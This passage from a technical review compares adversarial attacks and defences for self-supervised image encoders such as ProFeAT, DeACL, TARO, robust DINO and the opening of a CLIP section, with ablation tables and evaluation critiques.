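| Lower the similarity to the teacher | minimize cos( s(x′), t(x) ) | DeACL |
| Lower the similarity to the student's own clean features | minimize cos( s(x′), s(x) ) | ProFeAT, in part |
| Increase the distance to a reference embedding | maximize ‖ s(x′) − s₀(x) ‖² | FARE |

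L_con is the InfoNCE loss with x′ as one of the views. An embedding is a feature vector. In *Robust CLIP*, Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024) designed FARE for the image encoder of CLIP, which maps images and text to comparable vectors.

ProFeAT combines two of these objectives. With h as the frozen projection head, its attack minimizes

cos( h(s(x′)), h(t(x)) ) + cos( s(x′), s(x) )

The attack on the student's own features needs a random start, as in TRADES, because the similarity at the clean image is already at its maximum of 1, so the gradient there is zero.

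The attacks in DeACL and FARE have the same problem at the start of training, because the student is an exact copy of the reference network and the two give the same features for the same image. The problem fades as the networks diverge. Contrastive attacks normally avoid it because they compare two different views.

### What cosine similarity ignores

A two-input encoder shows how the choice of measure changes the attack. It multiplies the first input by 1 and the second by 10, so x = (1, 0.1) has the features (1, 1), a vector of length 1.41. With ε = 0.05, the attacker has four possible changes that use the full budget on both inputs.

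| Change to the inputs | New features | Distance moved | Cosine similarity | New length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (+0.05, −0.05) | (1.05, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.942 | 1.16 |
| (−0.05, −0.05) | (0.95, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.955 | 1.07 |
| (−0.05, +0.05) | (0.95, 1.5) | 0.50 | 0.976 | 1.78 |
| (+0.05, +0.05) | (1.05, 1.5) | 0.50 | 0.985 | 1.83 |

All four changes move the features by the same Euclidean distance, so an attack that maximizes this distance does not favor any of them. For a change (δ₁, δ₂), the squared distance is δ₁² + 100δ₂², and its gradient, (2δ₁, 200δ₂), is zero at the clean input. From a random start, each step pushes both inputs further in the directions they have already moved, so the starting point determines which corner the attack reaches.

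A cosine attack depends only on the ratio between the two features. If the random start lowers the second feature relative to the first, the attack ends at (+0.05, −0.05), which reduces cosine similarity the most. If the start raises the second feature relative to the first, the attack ends at (−0.05, +0.05) and lowers the similarity only to 0.976. A single random start can therefore miss the strongest attack.

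The cosine attack never produces the change (+0.05, +0.05), which mostly makes the vector longer. But that change could still fool a classifier. For example, if the classifier checks whether the two features sum to more than 2.3, the change flips its answer by raising the sum from 2.0 to 2.55. The strongest cosine attack lowers the sum to 1.55 and leaves the answer unchanged. Training only against cosine attacks could leave such a weakness in place.

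Schlarmann and colleagues chose Euclidean distance for this reason. Multiplying each image's features by a different positive number would leave every cosine similarity unchanged, yet it could badly disrupt a system that uses the lengths. Many models that answer questions about images take CLIP's vectors at their original length. Schlarmann and colleagues also prove that a small Euclidean distance protects cosine similarities. If training changes an image's vector from s₀(x) to s(x), its cosine similarity to any text vector changes by at most

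2 · ‖ s(x) − s₀(x) ‖ / max( ‖s(x)‖, ‖s₀(x)‖ )

The reverse isn't true, since two vectors can point the same way and have very different lengths.

### How a network can cheat a distance

A weakness of Euclidean distance is that a network can reduce it simply by shrinking all its features, as Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022) point out in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning*. Halving the features in the example would cut every distance to 0.25, but the next layer could double its weights to compensate, leaving the system no more robust than before. FARE prevents this by comparing the features with a fixed reference, since shrinking them would move them further from it.

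Nguyen, Lim and Torr instead have the encoder produce a Gaussian distribution over features for each image. Their attack searches for the perturbed image whose distribution has the largest KL divergence from the clean image's distribution, and training then reduces that divergence. Shrinking the means and the spreads by the same factor doesn't change the divergence. Shrinking only the means reduces it but also makes the distributions of different images overlap more, so a classifier tells them apart less well.

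This measure leads to a bound on the loss of any later classifier:

adversarial loss ≤ clean loss + (M/√2) · √K

K is the worst-case KL divergence for each image, averaged over all images, and M is a cap on the classifier's loss for a single image. If M is 3 and K is 0.02, an attack can raise the average loss by at most 0.3. K doesn't depend on labels, so one encoder can serve many tasks on the same kind of images. But PGD only approximates the worst case, so the measured K may be too low, and then the calculated bound isn't a guarantee. An encoder that gives every image the same distribution has a K of zero, so the clean loss still matters.

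### The choice of attack in ProFeAT

The choice of attack made little difference in ProFeAT. Addepalli and colleagues kept its training loss fixed and tried eight attacks on CIFAR-100 with a WideResNet-34-10. A "self" attack lowers the similarity to the student's own clean output, and a "teacher" attack lowers the similarity to the teacher's.

| Attack on the features | Attack on the head's output | Clean accuracy (%) | GAMA (%) |
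|---|---|---|---|
| Self | – | 61.62 | 26.62 |
| Self | Self | 61.30 | 26.75 |
| Teacher | Teacher | 60.84 | 26.78 |
| Teacher | – | 62.01 | 26.89 |
| – | Self | 61.09 | 27.00 |
| – | Teacher | 61.18 | 27.24 |
| Self | Teacher (ProFeAT) | 61.05 | 27.41 |
| Teacher | Self | 60.69 | 27.44 |

Robust accuracy stayed between 26.6% and 27.4%. The two attacks that mix both objectives did best, perhaps because they are more varied, but the gain is small. All eight use cosine similarity, so the experiment can't show whether a Euclidean or contrastive attack would do better.

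The number of attack steps also had little effect. Cutting it from five to two lowered accuracy under AutoAttack from 26.89% to 26.23% for ProFeAT and from 23.92% to 23.45% for DeACL. Supervised TRADES lost more, falling from 25.77% to 23.99%. By contrast, Gowal and colleagues found that BYORL, which has no frozen teacher, needed more than five steps to gain any real robustness on CIFAR-10. Fixed targets may make a student less dependent on a strong attack, though BYORL also differs in other ways.

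### Comparing attacked features with the teacher or the student

The training loss has a much larger effect than the attack. A loss can pull the student's attacked features directly towards the teacher's instead of comparing them with the student's own clean features. Zhang and colleagues tried this in DeACL and found that it worked less well. Addepalli and colleagues also tested it in ProFeAT.

| Term for attacked images | Clean accuracy (%) | GAMA (%) |
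|---|---|---|
| Student's own clean output, at both levels (ProFeAT) | 61.05 | 27.41 |
| Student's own at the features, teacher's at the head | 63.85 | 23.91 |
| Teacher's output, at both levels | 65.34 | 22.40 |

Using the teacher at both levels raised clean accuracy by 4.3 points and lowered robust accuracy by 5.0. This is probably because the student can reduce the teacher-matching loss by copying the teacher better on clean images, even if attacks still move its features just as far. A smoothness loss within the student does not reward better copying, and it lets the clean and attacked features move together to values that are easier to defend.

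Addepalli and colleagues report this comparison at only one smoothness weight, 8. Some of the difference may therefore be an ordinary trade-off between clean and robust accuracy, which could change with another weight. FARE pulls attacked features towards those of the original encoder, despite the drawback, because systems already built on that encoder must still be able to use them.

### Why each term is needed at two levels

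The simpler design that ProFeAT avoids, with distillation only at the head and smoothness only at the features, failed almost completely.

| Loss on the features | Loss on the head's output | Clean accuracy (%) | GAMA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | Distillation | 59.72 | 1.38 |
| Smoothness | Both | 59.22 | 26.50 |
| Both | Distillation | 61.69 | 26.40 |
| Distillation | Both | 62.24 | 25.97 |
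| Both | Smoothness | 49.59 | 25.35 |
| Both | Both (ProFeAT) | 61.05 | 27.41 |

Changing the smoothness weight didn't rescue the simpler design.

| Smoothness weight | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy (%) | 67.34 | 51.99 | 31.34 | 11.59 | 8.23 |
| GAMA (%) | 0.46 | 0.71 | 7.81 | 2.55 | 2.61 |

The network learned useful but non-robust features when the weight was low, but the features collapsed when it was high, and clean accuracy fell towards the chance level of 1%. Clean accuracy was higher at a weight of 8, the value in the previous table, than at 5, which also suggests that training was unstable.

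Addepalli and colleagues describe this as a hard optimization problem but don't explain the mechanism. One possibility is that the network inflates cosine similarity by adding a large shared component to every feature vector. The vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine similarity of 0.98, even though their second numbers have opposite signs. Such a change would barely affect the smoothness loss. If the head's output depended little on the shared component, the distillation loss could also stay low.

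The other rows fit this explanation. Adding distillation at the features makes them point in nearly the same direction as the teacher's features, which limits any shared component. Adding smoothness at the head penalizes changes that the large component would otherwise hide. Either addition brought robust accuracy back to about 26.5%. Measuring the average feature vector in the failed networks would test this explanation directly.

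### Attacks aimed at another image

All the attacks in ProFeAT push features away from a starting point without a target. Kim, Ha and colleagues (2022) argue in *Effective Targeted Attacks for Adversarial Self-Supervised Learning* that this is a serious weakness in methods without negatives. Any direction away from the clean features increases the loss, but many of those directions don't lead towards another class. A contrastive attack also pulls the image towards its negatives.

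Their method, TARO, picks another image from the batch as a target and searches for the x′ that maximizes

cos( s(x′), s(x_target) )

TARO chooses the target without labels by adding the cosine similarity between the features of the attacked image and each candidate to an entropy score meant to favour images that are ambiguous to the network. When the attacked image was an aeroplane, about a third of the chosen targets were ships or birds, the classes that a supervised robust network most often confused with aeroplanes. The network is then trained to bring the features of the attacked views back towards those of the clean view.

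The table gives linear-probe results on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18. "Untargeted" means that the attack raises the method's usual training loss.

| Method | Attack in training | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BYOL | Untargeted | 72.65 | 16.20 | 0.01 |
| BYOL | TARO | 84.52 | 31.20 | 22.01 |
| SimSiam | Untargeted | 71.78 | 32.28 | 24.41 |
| SimSiam | TARO | 74.87 | 44.71 | 36.39 |
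| RoCL | Untargeted | 78.14 | 42.89 | 27.19 |
| RoCL | TARO | 80.06 | 45.37 | 27.95 |
| ACL | Untargeted | 79.96 | 39.37 | 35.97 |
| ACL | TARO | 78.45 | 39.71 | 35.81 |

TARO greatly improved the two methods that don't use negatives and barely changed the contrastive ones, as expected from the argument. With TARO, SimSiam matched ACL under AutoAttack.

The gain for BYOL is less convincing because the untargeted version is so weak. That version reimplements BYORL, for which Gowal and colleagues reported 37.88% robust accuracy with the same number of attack steps. They used a larger network and trained the linear layer on adversarial images, but BYOL reached only 29.91% even with TARO and a linear layer trained that way.

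Most of the benefit comes from having a target, even a random one. With random targets, SimSiam's accuracy under PGD-20 rose from 32.28% to 42.85%, and TARO's selection added less than two points. Choosing targets by similarity alone gave 44.59%, while entropy alone gave 40.35%, which is worse than random. Selecting targets adds less than 5% to the training time.

Kim, Ha and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain the gain: for a linear encoder, an attack without negatives produces smaller perturbations than a contrastive or targeted attack. This can't be right as stated, because the change that moves a linear encoder's features furthest uses the whole budget, so no allowed perturbation can be larger. The attacks must differ in direction instead, and the experiments support that simpler explanation.

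### How feature attacks can mislead evaluation

A network trained against attacks on its features may resist some attacks on a classifier much better than it resists others. The table compares PGD-20 with AutoAttack for the distillation methods and two baselines, using a linear probe on a WideResNet-34-10.

| Dataset | Method | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Supervised TRADES | 54.29 | 51.59 | 2.7 |
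| CIFAR-10 | DynACL++ | 48.28 | 45.50 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeACL | 57.09 | 48.85 | 8.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | ProFeAT | 54.50 | 51.95 | 2.6 |
| CIFAR-100 | Supervised TRADES | 28.86 | 25.72 | 3.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | DynACL++ | 23.42 | 20.58 | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | DeACL | 32.66 | 23.82 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | ProFeAT | 31.96 | 26.81 | 5.2 |

On CIFAR-10, DeACL appears 2.6 points more robust than ProFeAT under PGD-20 but is 3.1 points less robust under AutoAttack. The order also reverses on CIFAR-100, so choosing between them by PGD-20 would favor the less robust method on both datasets.

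Addepalli and colleagues read a large gap as a sign of gradient masking and report less masking for ProFeAT than for any baseline. ProFeAT's gap is smaller than DeACL's, but on CIFAR-100 TRADES and DynACL++ both have smaller gaps than ProFeAT. DeACL's gradients are still useful to an attacker. On CIFAR-100, GAMA, a single attack that also follows gradients, lowered DeACL's accuracy to 24.66%, within a point of its accuracy under AutoAttack, so PGD-20 seems to use those gradients poorly.

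Attacking the wrong part of the system can also give misleading results. Addepalli and colleagues attacked a linear classifier on DeACL's CIFAR-100 features and tested the resulting images on a nearest-neighbour classifier, which scored 31.26%, compared with 24.66% for the linear one. They warn that the higher score doesn't mean the nearest-neighbour classifier is more robust, because the attack targeted the linear one. Testing an encoder only with feature attacks can mislead too, because the change that moves the features furthest may not be the one that best fools a classifier.

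The smoothness loss may contribute to gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (2024) found that supervised TRADES sometimes produces networks that look more robust than they are. It compares TRADES to logit pairing, an earlier defence that trained networks to give similar scores to paired images. Researchers abandoned logit pairing because its robustness was unreliable. According to *Auto-ART* (2026), a review of robustness testing, the problem with TRADES depends on the batch size, learning rate and smoothness weight. DeACL and ProFeAT apply a similar loss to features, so they may be sensitive to the same settings.

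Recent work also criticizes relying on a single PGD score. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) stresses that such scores depend on the attack's settings and implementation. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy*, propose a way to rank networks without running an attack. They compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels and measure how well its edges line up with those in the image, because they hypothesize that robust networks are most sensitive along the outlines of objects.

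Across 38 models, the method ranked about 84% of model pairs the same way as PGD or AutoAttack. It ranked 14 image classifiers in 18 seconds, while AutoAttack took 5.4 hours on one large classifier. Wang and colleagues suggest using it to screen models before a full test. At that level of agreement, it couldn't reliably rank models that differ by only three points, as DeACL and ProFeAT do. It also uses a model's predictions to define the loss, so an encoder alone would still need a classifier or some other objective.

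## Larger networks and pretrained image encoders

Most of the experiments so far used a ResNet-18 (11 million parameters) on images 32 pixels wide. Practitioners usually start from much larger encoders that someone else has pretrained on full-sized photographs, so it matters whether the label-free methods still work at that scale.

### Network size on CIFAR

Addepalli and colleagues compared methods on a ResNet-18 and on a WideResNet-34-10, which has 46 million parameters. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack with a linear probe.

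| Method | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 (%) | CIFAR-10, WideResNet (%) | CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 (%) | CIFAR-100, WideResNet (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised TRADES | 47.60 | 51.59 | 23.14 | 25.72 |
| DynACL++ | 46.46 | 45.50 | 20.05 | 20.58 |
| DeACL | 48.15 | 48.85 | 21.91 | 23.82 |
| ProFeAT | 47.02 | 51.95 | 22.61 | 26.81 |

The larger network raised TRADES by four points on CIFAR-10 and ProFeAT by nearly five, but DeACL gained less than a point. ProFeAT is the only label-free method here that beats TRADES on the larger network. Its lead on CIFAR-10 is only 0.36 points, which is hard to interpret because the paper gives no run-to-run variation for TRADES. Its 1.1-point lead on CIFAR-100 is more convincing.

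Two more networks fill in the picture on CIFAR-100.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | DeACL clean (%) | DeACL AutoAttack (%) | ProFeAT clean (%) | ProFeAT AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 11 | 51.53 | 21.91 | 53.47 | 22.61 |
| ResNet-50 | 24 | 53.30 | 23.00 | 59.34 | 25.86 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 46 | 52.92 | 23.82 | 61.08 | 26.81 |
| ViT-B/16 | 86 | 61.34 | 17.49 | 65.08 | 21.52 |

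The vision transformer, ViT-B/16, had the highest clean accuracy and the lowest robust accuracy with both methods. It isn't directly comparable with the other networks, because its teacher was trained on ImageNet and theirs on CIFAR-100. Its low robustness could come from the architecture, the different dataset or the size.

The largest of these networks has 86 million parameters, far fewer than the largest DINOv2 encoder, which has about 1.1 billion.

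### Why ProFeAT gains more from size

Addepalli and colleagues give two reasons why ProFeAT helps larger networks more. A larger student can copy the teacher's training task more closely, so it benefits more from a projection head that absorbs some of the copying. Larger networks also need more varied training data, which ProFeAT's stronger augmentation supplies.

Both reasons are plausible, but the paper doesn't measure overfitting to the teacher at different sizes. The ResNet-50 results don't fit the first reason very well. ProFeAT's lead over DeACL under AutoAttack grows from 0.7 points on the ResNet-18 to 2.9 on the ResNet-50, then stays at 3.0 on the WideResNet, which has twice as many parameters. If overfitting rose steadily with size, the lead should keep growing.

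A better teacher could also account for much of the gain from size. The WideResNet student learned from a WideResNet teacher, and a larger teacher probably has better features to copy. Training one teacher for longer raised ProFeAT's robust accuracy by more than six points.

A direct test of the overfitting explanation would be to train students of several sizes from the same fixed teacher, with and without the head and with weak and strong augmentation. If the explanation is right, larger students without a head should resemble the teacher more closely, and the head should improve clean accuracy more in larger students.

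### Transfer to other datasets

A larger network doesn't always improve robustness transfer. The next table gives AutoAttack accuracy on STL-10 for encoders pretrained on CIFAR, with a linear layer fitted on top.

| Pretraining data | Method | ResNet-18 (%) | WideResNet-34-10 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Supervised | 22.26 | 30.49 |
| CIFAR-10 | DeACL | 30.71 | 28.43 |
| CIFAR-10 | ProFeAT | 30.95 | 31.65 |
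| CIFAR-100 | Supervised | 19.54 | 11.26 |
| CIFAR-100 | DeACL | 16.25 | 13.49 |
| CIFAR-100 | ProFeAT | 20.55 | 19.46 |

ProFeAT did best in every column, but its advantage over the supervised encoder ranged from one point to nearly nine. STL-10 shares nine of its ten classes with CIFAR-10, so pretraining on CIFAR-10 is the easier case. With CIFAR-100 pretraining, all three methods were less robust with the larger network, even though they had become more robust on CIFAR-100 itself. The larger networks may have learned robustness more specific to their training images.

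Addepalli and colleagues also transferred the WideResNets to Caltech-101, which has only 17 to 30 images per class, by adversarially fine-tuning the full networks with TRADES for 25 epochs. Among encoders trained on CIFAR-10, ProFeAT reached 42.12% accuracy under the GAMA attack, compared with 39.40% for the supervised encoder and 39.18% for DeACL. Among those trained on CIFAR-100, ProFeAT and the supervised encoder had nearly the same accuracy under attack, at 41.25% and 41.02%, and the supervised encoder had slightly higher clean accuracy.

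### Adversarial pretraining on part of ImageNet

Joint training takes longer on larger datasets. In *Efficient Adversarial Contrastive Learning via Robustness-Aware Coreset Selection*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) estimated that ACL on all of ImageNet would take 650 hours on four graphics cards, even with the images shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. Their method selects a small part of the data, called a coreset, without using labels, and trains on that.

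The method looks for training images that will make the network's outputs more stable under attack. It measures stability on a small set of held-out images, as the divergence between the outputs for clean and attacked versions. Testing every possible subset would be impossible, so the method builds one greedily:

1. Split the training set into batches of 512 images and compute the gradient of the ACL loss on each batch.
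2. Compute the gradient of the divergence on the held-out images.
3. Add the batch whose gradient has the largest dot product with the one from step 2, and take a trial training step on that batch.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the subset reaches the chosen size, such as 5%, 10% or 20% of the data.

A large dot product means a training step on the batch should also reduce the divergence. To save time, the selection uses a three-step attack and computes gradients only for the projection head. In the CIFAR experiments, ACL trained on the full dataset for the first 100 epochs, then on a coreset reselected every 20 epochs.

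The method selects whole batches of 512 images, so on CIFAR-10 a 20% coreset is 19 of about 98 batches. The chosen batches consistently gave better encoders than random ones, even though mixtures of so many images might be expected to be too similar for the choice to matter. Xu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for the greedy search, but it subtracts a term that grows with the number of selected images, so the experiments are the better evidence.

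On CIFAR-10, the method made ACL and DynACL about four times faster with little loss of robustness. Xu and colleagues also pretrained a WideResNet-28-10 on ImageNet and tested it on CIFAR-10.

| Pretraining on ImageNet | Hours | Linear probe, clean (%) | Linear probe, AutoAttack (%) | Full fine-tuning, clean (%) | Full fine-tuning, AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive | 147.4 | 84.36 | 0.01 | 86.63 | 49.71 |
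| ACL, random subset | 94.3 | 68.75 | 15.89 | 84.75 | 50.12 |
| ACL, coreset | 111.8 | 70.02 | 22.45 | 85.23 | 52.21 |

Selecting the coreset added 17.5 hours and raised robust accuracy under a linear probe by 6.6 points compared with a random subset. After adversarial full fine-tuning, the coreset encoder's robust accuracy was only 2.5 points higher than that of an encoder with no adversarial pretraining.

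The coreset run took about a sixth of the estimated time for the full dataset. Xu and colleagues never ran ACL on the full dataset, so it is unknown how much robustness was lost by skipping most of the images. Because the images were small, the run tested ACL on ImageNet's variety more than on its normal resolution. BYORL had already produced robust ImageNet encoders, but with much more computation per update.

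### Making DINO robust

Fine-tuning a public encoder removes the need to pretrain one. DINO, like BYOL, trains an encoder to match the output of a slowly updated copy of itself. DINOv2 extends this approach to 142 million curated images. Neither resists adversarial attacks on its own. According to *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models* (2025), self-supervised encoders are more robust than supervised ones to ordinary image corruptions, but DINO is no more robust than a supervised encoder to adversarial examples.

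*Benchmarking Robust Self-Supervised Learning Across Diverse Downstream Tasks* applied DeACL to a DINO ViT-B/16 on ImageNet, with the original encoder as the teacher. It then froze the resulting encoder and trained linear layers for classification, segmentation and depth estimation. Classification gives one label per image, while segmentation and depth estimation are dense tasks, which need a prediction for every pixel. Segmentation labels each pixel with the object it belongs to, and depth estimation predicts the distance from the camera at each pixel.

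For each task, the benchmark ran one attack that moves the features as far as possible and another that raises the error on the task itself. Each cell below gives the result for the original DINO, then for the DeACL version. Segmentation scores measure how much the predicted and true regions overlap. For depth error, lower is better.

| Task and dataset | No attack | Feature attack | Task attack |
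|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, CIFAR-10 (%) | 94 → 91 | 1 → 73 | 0 → 2 |
| Classification, CIFAR-100 (%) | 76 → 72 | 0 → 55 | 0 → 3 |
| Classification, STL-10 (%) | 98 → 97 | 0 → 83 | 0 → 23 |
| Segmentation, ADE20K (%) | 27 → 24 | 1 → 14 | 1 → 1 |
| Segmentation, Cityscapes (%) | 45 → 36 | 6 → 31 | 6 → 3 |
| Segmentation, PASCAL VOC (%) | 56 → 51 | 6 → 30 | 0 → 2 |
| Depth error, NYU-Depth | 0.61 → 0.68 | 1.28 → 0.92 | 1.79 → 1.71 |

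Segmentation and depth estimation followed the same pattern as classification, with clear gains under the feature attack and almost none under the task attack. The encoder also lost some quality on clean images, most of all on Cityscapes, where its score fell by a fifth. In this experiment, robustness learned on features did not usefully carry over to dense tasks.

The only clear gain under a task attack was on STL-10, whose images come from ImageNet. This fits the benchmark's explanation that the datasets were mismatched, but the difference in perturbation budgets could matter just as much. Training used a budget of 4/255 and the tests used 8/255, so the attacker could change each pixel twice as much as in training.

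The benchmark also describes training with attacks on the original encoder, whereas DeACL trains with attacks on the student. A student can learn to resist attacks on a fixed network and still be vulnerable to attacks on itself, so if the description is accurate, the benchmark tested a weaker method than DeACL. A rerun with training attacks on the student and tests at 4/255 would show how much of the failure comes from these choices.

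A later experiment was more successful, though on a different kind of task. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned DINO and DINOv2 on ImageNet with FARE, which needs only an image encoder. They call the results the first adversarially robust DINO models, although DINO had been adversarially trained for the benchmark the year before.

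Their test measures whether the encoder can identify which of two images people judged more similar to a reference image. The encoder's choice is the image with the higher cosine similarity to the reference, so the test needs no extra classifier. The attacker alters the reference image by up to 4/255, the same budget as in training, to cause a wrong choice.

| Encoder | NIGHTS, clean (%) | NIGHTS, attacked (%) | BAPPS, clean (%) | BAPPS, attacked (%) |
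|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINO | 90.2 | 1.1 | 71.5 | 0.1 |
| Robust DINO | 90.9 | 72.2 | 74.4 | 23.7 |

NIGHTS uses large synthetic images, while BAPPS uses small patches of photographs with various distortions. The robust DINO kept most of its accuracy on NIGHTS, but on BAPPS it fell well below the 50% expected from guessing. On clean images, the robust DINO and DINOv2 were both slightly better than the originals. Croce and colleagues suggest that adversarial training brings the features closer to human judgements of similarity, which would explain why the usual loss of clean accuracy doesn't occur here.

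This attack targets the task itself, unlike the benchmark's feature attack, so a DINO encoder can resist task attacks. However, the test only compares whole images, so it does not show whether FARE would protect segmentation or depth estimation.

### Defences that leave the encoder unchanged

Two cheaper defences for DINOv2 don't retrain the encoder at all. Pulfer, Belousov and Voloshynovskiy (2025), in *Robustness Tokens*, add ten learned vectors to the list of image patches that the transformer processes. Training adjusts only these vectors, r, to maximize

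cos( f([r, x]), f(x) ) + cos( f([r, x′]), f(x) )

Here f is the frozen encoder, x is the clean image and x′ is an image attacked to fool f when the extra vectors are absent. The first term preserves the clean features, and the second restores them when the image has been attacked. Training needs only 1,600 images and about 200 steps.

In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) alter the image before it reaches the encoder. Their method rounds each colour channel to a few levels, three in one of the best versions, and passes each pixel's rounding error on to neighbouring pixels. This is Floyd–Steinberg dithering, an old technique for displaying pictures with few colours. A blur then smooths the resulting speckle. The rounding and the blur destroy much of the fine pattern the attacker added.

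The two papers used different datasets and budgets, so the rows below are not a ranking. In cells with two numbers, the first is the score without the defence and the second is the score with it.

| Defence and encoder | Attacker knows of the defence | Classification, clean (%) | Classification, attacked (%) | Segmentation, attacked (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness Tokens, small DINOv2 | No | 80.0 → 78.5 | 0.0 → 31.9 | 2.8 → 24.6 |
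| Robustness Tokens, large DINOv2 | No | 85.5 → 84.2 | 0.3 → 62.9 | 4.5 → 21.2 |
| Dithering and blur, small DINOv2 | No | 94.9 → 90.8 | 0.4 → 79.6 | 21.3 → 64.6 |
| Dithering and blur, small DINOv2 | In part | 94.9 → 90.8 | 77.3 | 63.2 |

Pulfer and colleagues call their attacks white-box because the attacker has all the weights of DINOv2. But the attacker doesn't have the added vectors, so the attacks are built against the undefended encoder and then tested on the defended one. Their AutoAttack results, such as 60.1% for the large encoder, rest on the same assumption. They acknowledge that an attacker could train a similar set of vectors and use them to build a better attack. Training those vectors would take little compute, for the same reason that the defence does.

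Their attacks are also weaker than the nominal budget of 8/255 suggests, because a separate limit on image quality keeps the typical (root-mean-square) change to about 2.5 levels per pixel. An attack that used the whole budget on every pixel would change each one by 8 levels.

Belousov and colleagues used a budget of 3/255 and tested an attacker who expects dithering. Rounding has no useful gradient, so this attacker rounds the image during the attack but computes gradients as if the rounding had not happened. Classification accuracy fell only from 79.55% to 77.33%.

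That result probably overstates the defence's robustness. The attack as described imitates the rounding but not the blur, which would be easy to differentiate and include. One version of the attack, which rounds the image at every step, was so weak that an undefended DINOv2 kept 91.61% accuracy, compared with 0.39% under the ordinary attack. The reported figure is the worst case over several versions, but a stronger attack on the complete defence could well lower it.

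The blur also accounts for much of the robustness. Under ordinary PGD, blurring alone gave 88.60% accuracy, and dithering with blur gave 88.99%. Dithering helped more against the strongest attack, which is designed to survive changes to the image, adding about ten points to the 69.72% from blurring alone. It also reduced the depth estimation error under that attack from 4.11 to 0.80, but raised the error on clean images from 0.55 to 0.68.

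*Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* proposes a heavier defence, ZePAD, against the same kind of uninformed attacker, who works from the public encoder and not from the defended system. ZePAD combines two public encoders, adversarially fine-tuned with labels, with a third encoder trained only on clean local images. It gives more weight to the encoders that are more confident about an image. None of these results are comparable with linear-probe scores for DeACL or ProFeAT, where AutoAttack has full access to the encoder and classifier.

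### Size and training data without adversarial training

Making DINOv2 larger does almost nothing by itself to protect it against gradient attacks. Pulfer and colleagues found that the largest version kept 0.3% classification accuracy under attack with no defence. But larger versions benefit more from some defences. Belousov and colleagues tested three-level dithering without blur against their strongest uninformed attack and measured image-retrieval scores of 72.03% for the small DINOv2, 82.76% for the base version and 88.85% for the large one.

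Larger encoders can also do worse under attack. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a defended system that finds defects after seeing four normal examples. Under PGD-20 at 8/255, the small DINOv2 beat the base and large versions by 6 to 13 points at detecting defective images. The paper suggests that deeper networks amplify small changes in the input. But the small encoder also does best without an attack, so part of the difference may be unrelated to robustness.

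Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, looked for a general trend across 36 models trained on 1.2 million to 22 billion images. They altered images with colour shifts, geometric masks, added objects, common corruptions and changes of artistic style. For each model, they took the images it had classified correctly and measured the share it got wrong after the alteration.

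On average, ten times more training data lowered this failure rate by 3.2 points, and ten times more parameters lowered it by 13.4 points. Larger models usually train on more data, so Zimmerli and colleagues also fitted both factors together:

failure rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 · log₁₀(images) − 12.53 · log₁₀(parameters)

After accounting for model size, training on ten times more data lowers the failure rate by only about half a point. The largest DINOv2 had the lowest failure rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images came close. Zimmerli and colleagues credit DINOv2's carefully curated data, though the models also differ in architecture and training method.

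These alterations have no perturbation budget and don't use the model's gradients, so accuracy on them doesn't measure robustness to PGD or AutoAttack. The DINOv2 family performs best in this comparison but loses nearly all its accuracy under gradient-based attacks. Zimmerli and colleagues list such attacks as future work, and the trend they report gives no reason to expect that a larger encoder or dataset could replace adversarial training.

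## Adversarial fine-tuning of CLIP

FARE, the method that made DINO resist attacks on image comparisons, began as a defence for CLIP, an encoder that links images to text. Defending CLIP matters more than defending most encoders because developers build many other systems directly on its features.

### Learning from captions

CLIP consists of an image encoder and a text encoder. Their output vectors have the same number of entries, so cosine similarity can compare a picture with a sentence. OpenAI trained both on 400 million images from the web, each with the text that accompanied it. For a batch of N pairs, let cᵢⱼ be the similarity between image i and caption j, and let τ be the temperature. The loss is

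L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(cᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(cᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(cⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first term falls when an image matches its own caption better than the other captions in the batch, and the second falls when a caption matches its own image better than the other images. The loss is InfoNCE again, with a caption in place of SimCLR's second view.

CLIP is self-supervised only in a loose sense. Nobody labelled the images for training, and the loss uses only which text came with which image. But people wrote those texts, and a caption that names a breed of dog gives the model much the same information as a label.

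Because CLIP trains on captions, it can classify images zero-shot, meaning without training on the classes in question. The user writes a sentence such as "A photo of a dog" for each class, encodes the sentences, and picks the class whose embedding has the highest cosine similarity to the image's embedding. With ViT-L/14, a large vision transformer, CLIP reaches 74.9% zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet, but accuracy drops to zero under attack with a perturbation budget of 2/255.

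Vision-language models, which answer questions about images, are also vulnerable to adversarial images. LLaVA and OpenFlamingo both connect a frozen CLIP image encoder to a language model. Schlarmann and colleagues made adversarial images against OpenFlamingo and showed them to LLaVA, which has a different language model. On COCO, a set of everyday photographs, LLaVA's captioning score fell from 115.5 to 25.5 on CIDEr, which measures agreement with captions written by people and can exceed 100. An attacker who knows only which image encoder a system uses may therefore be able to attack it.

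### TeCoA: fine-tuning on class names

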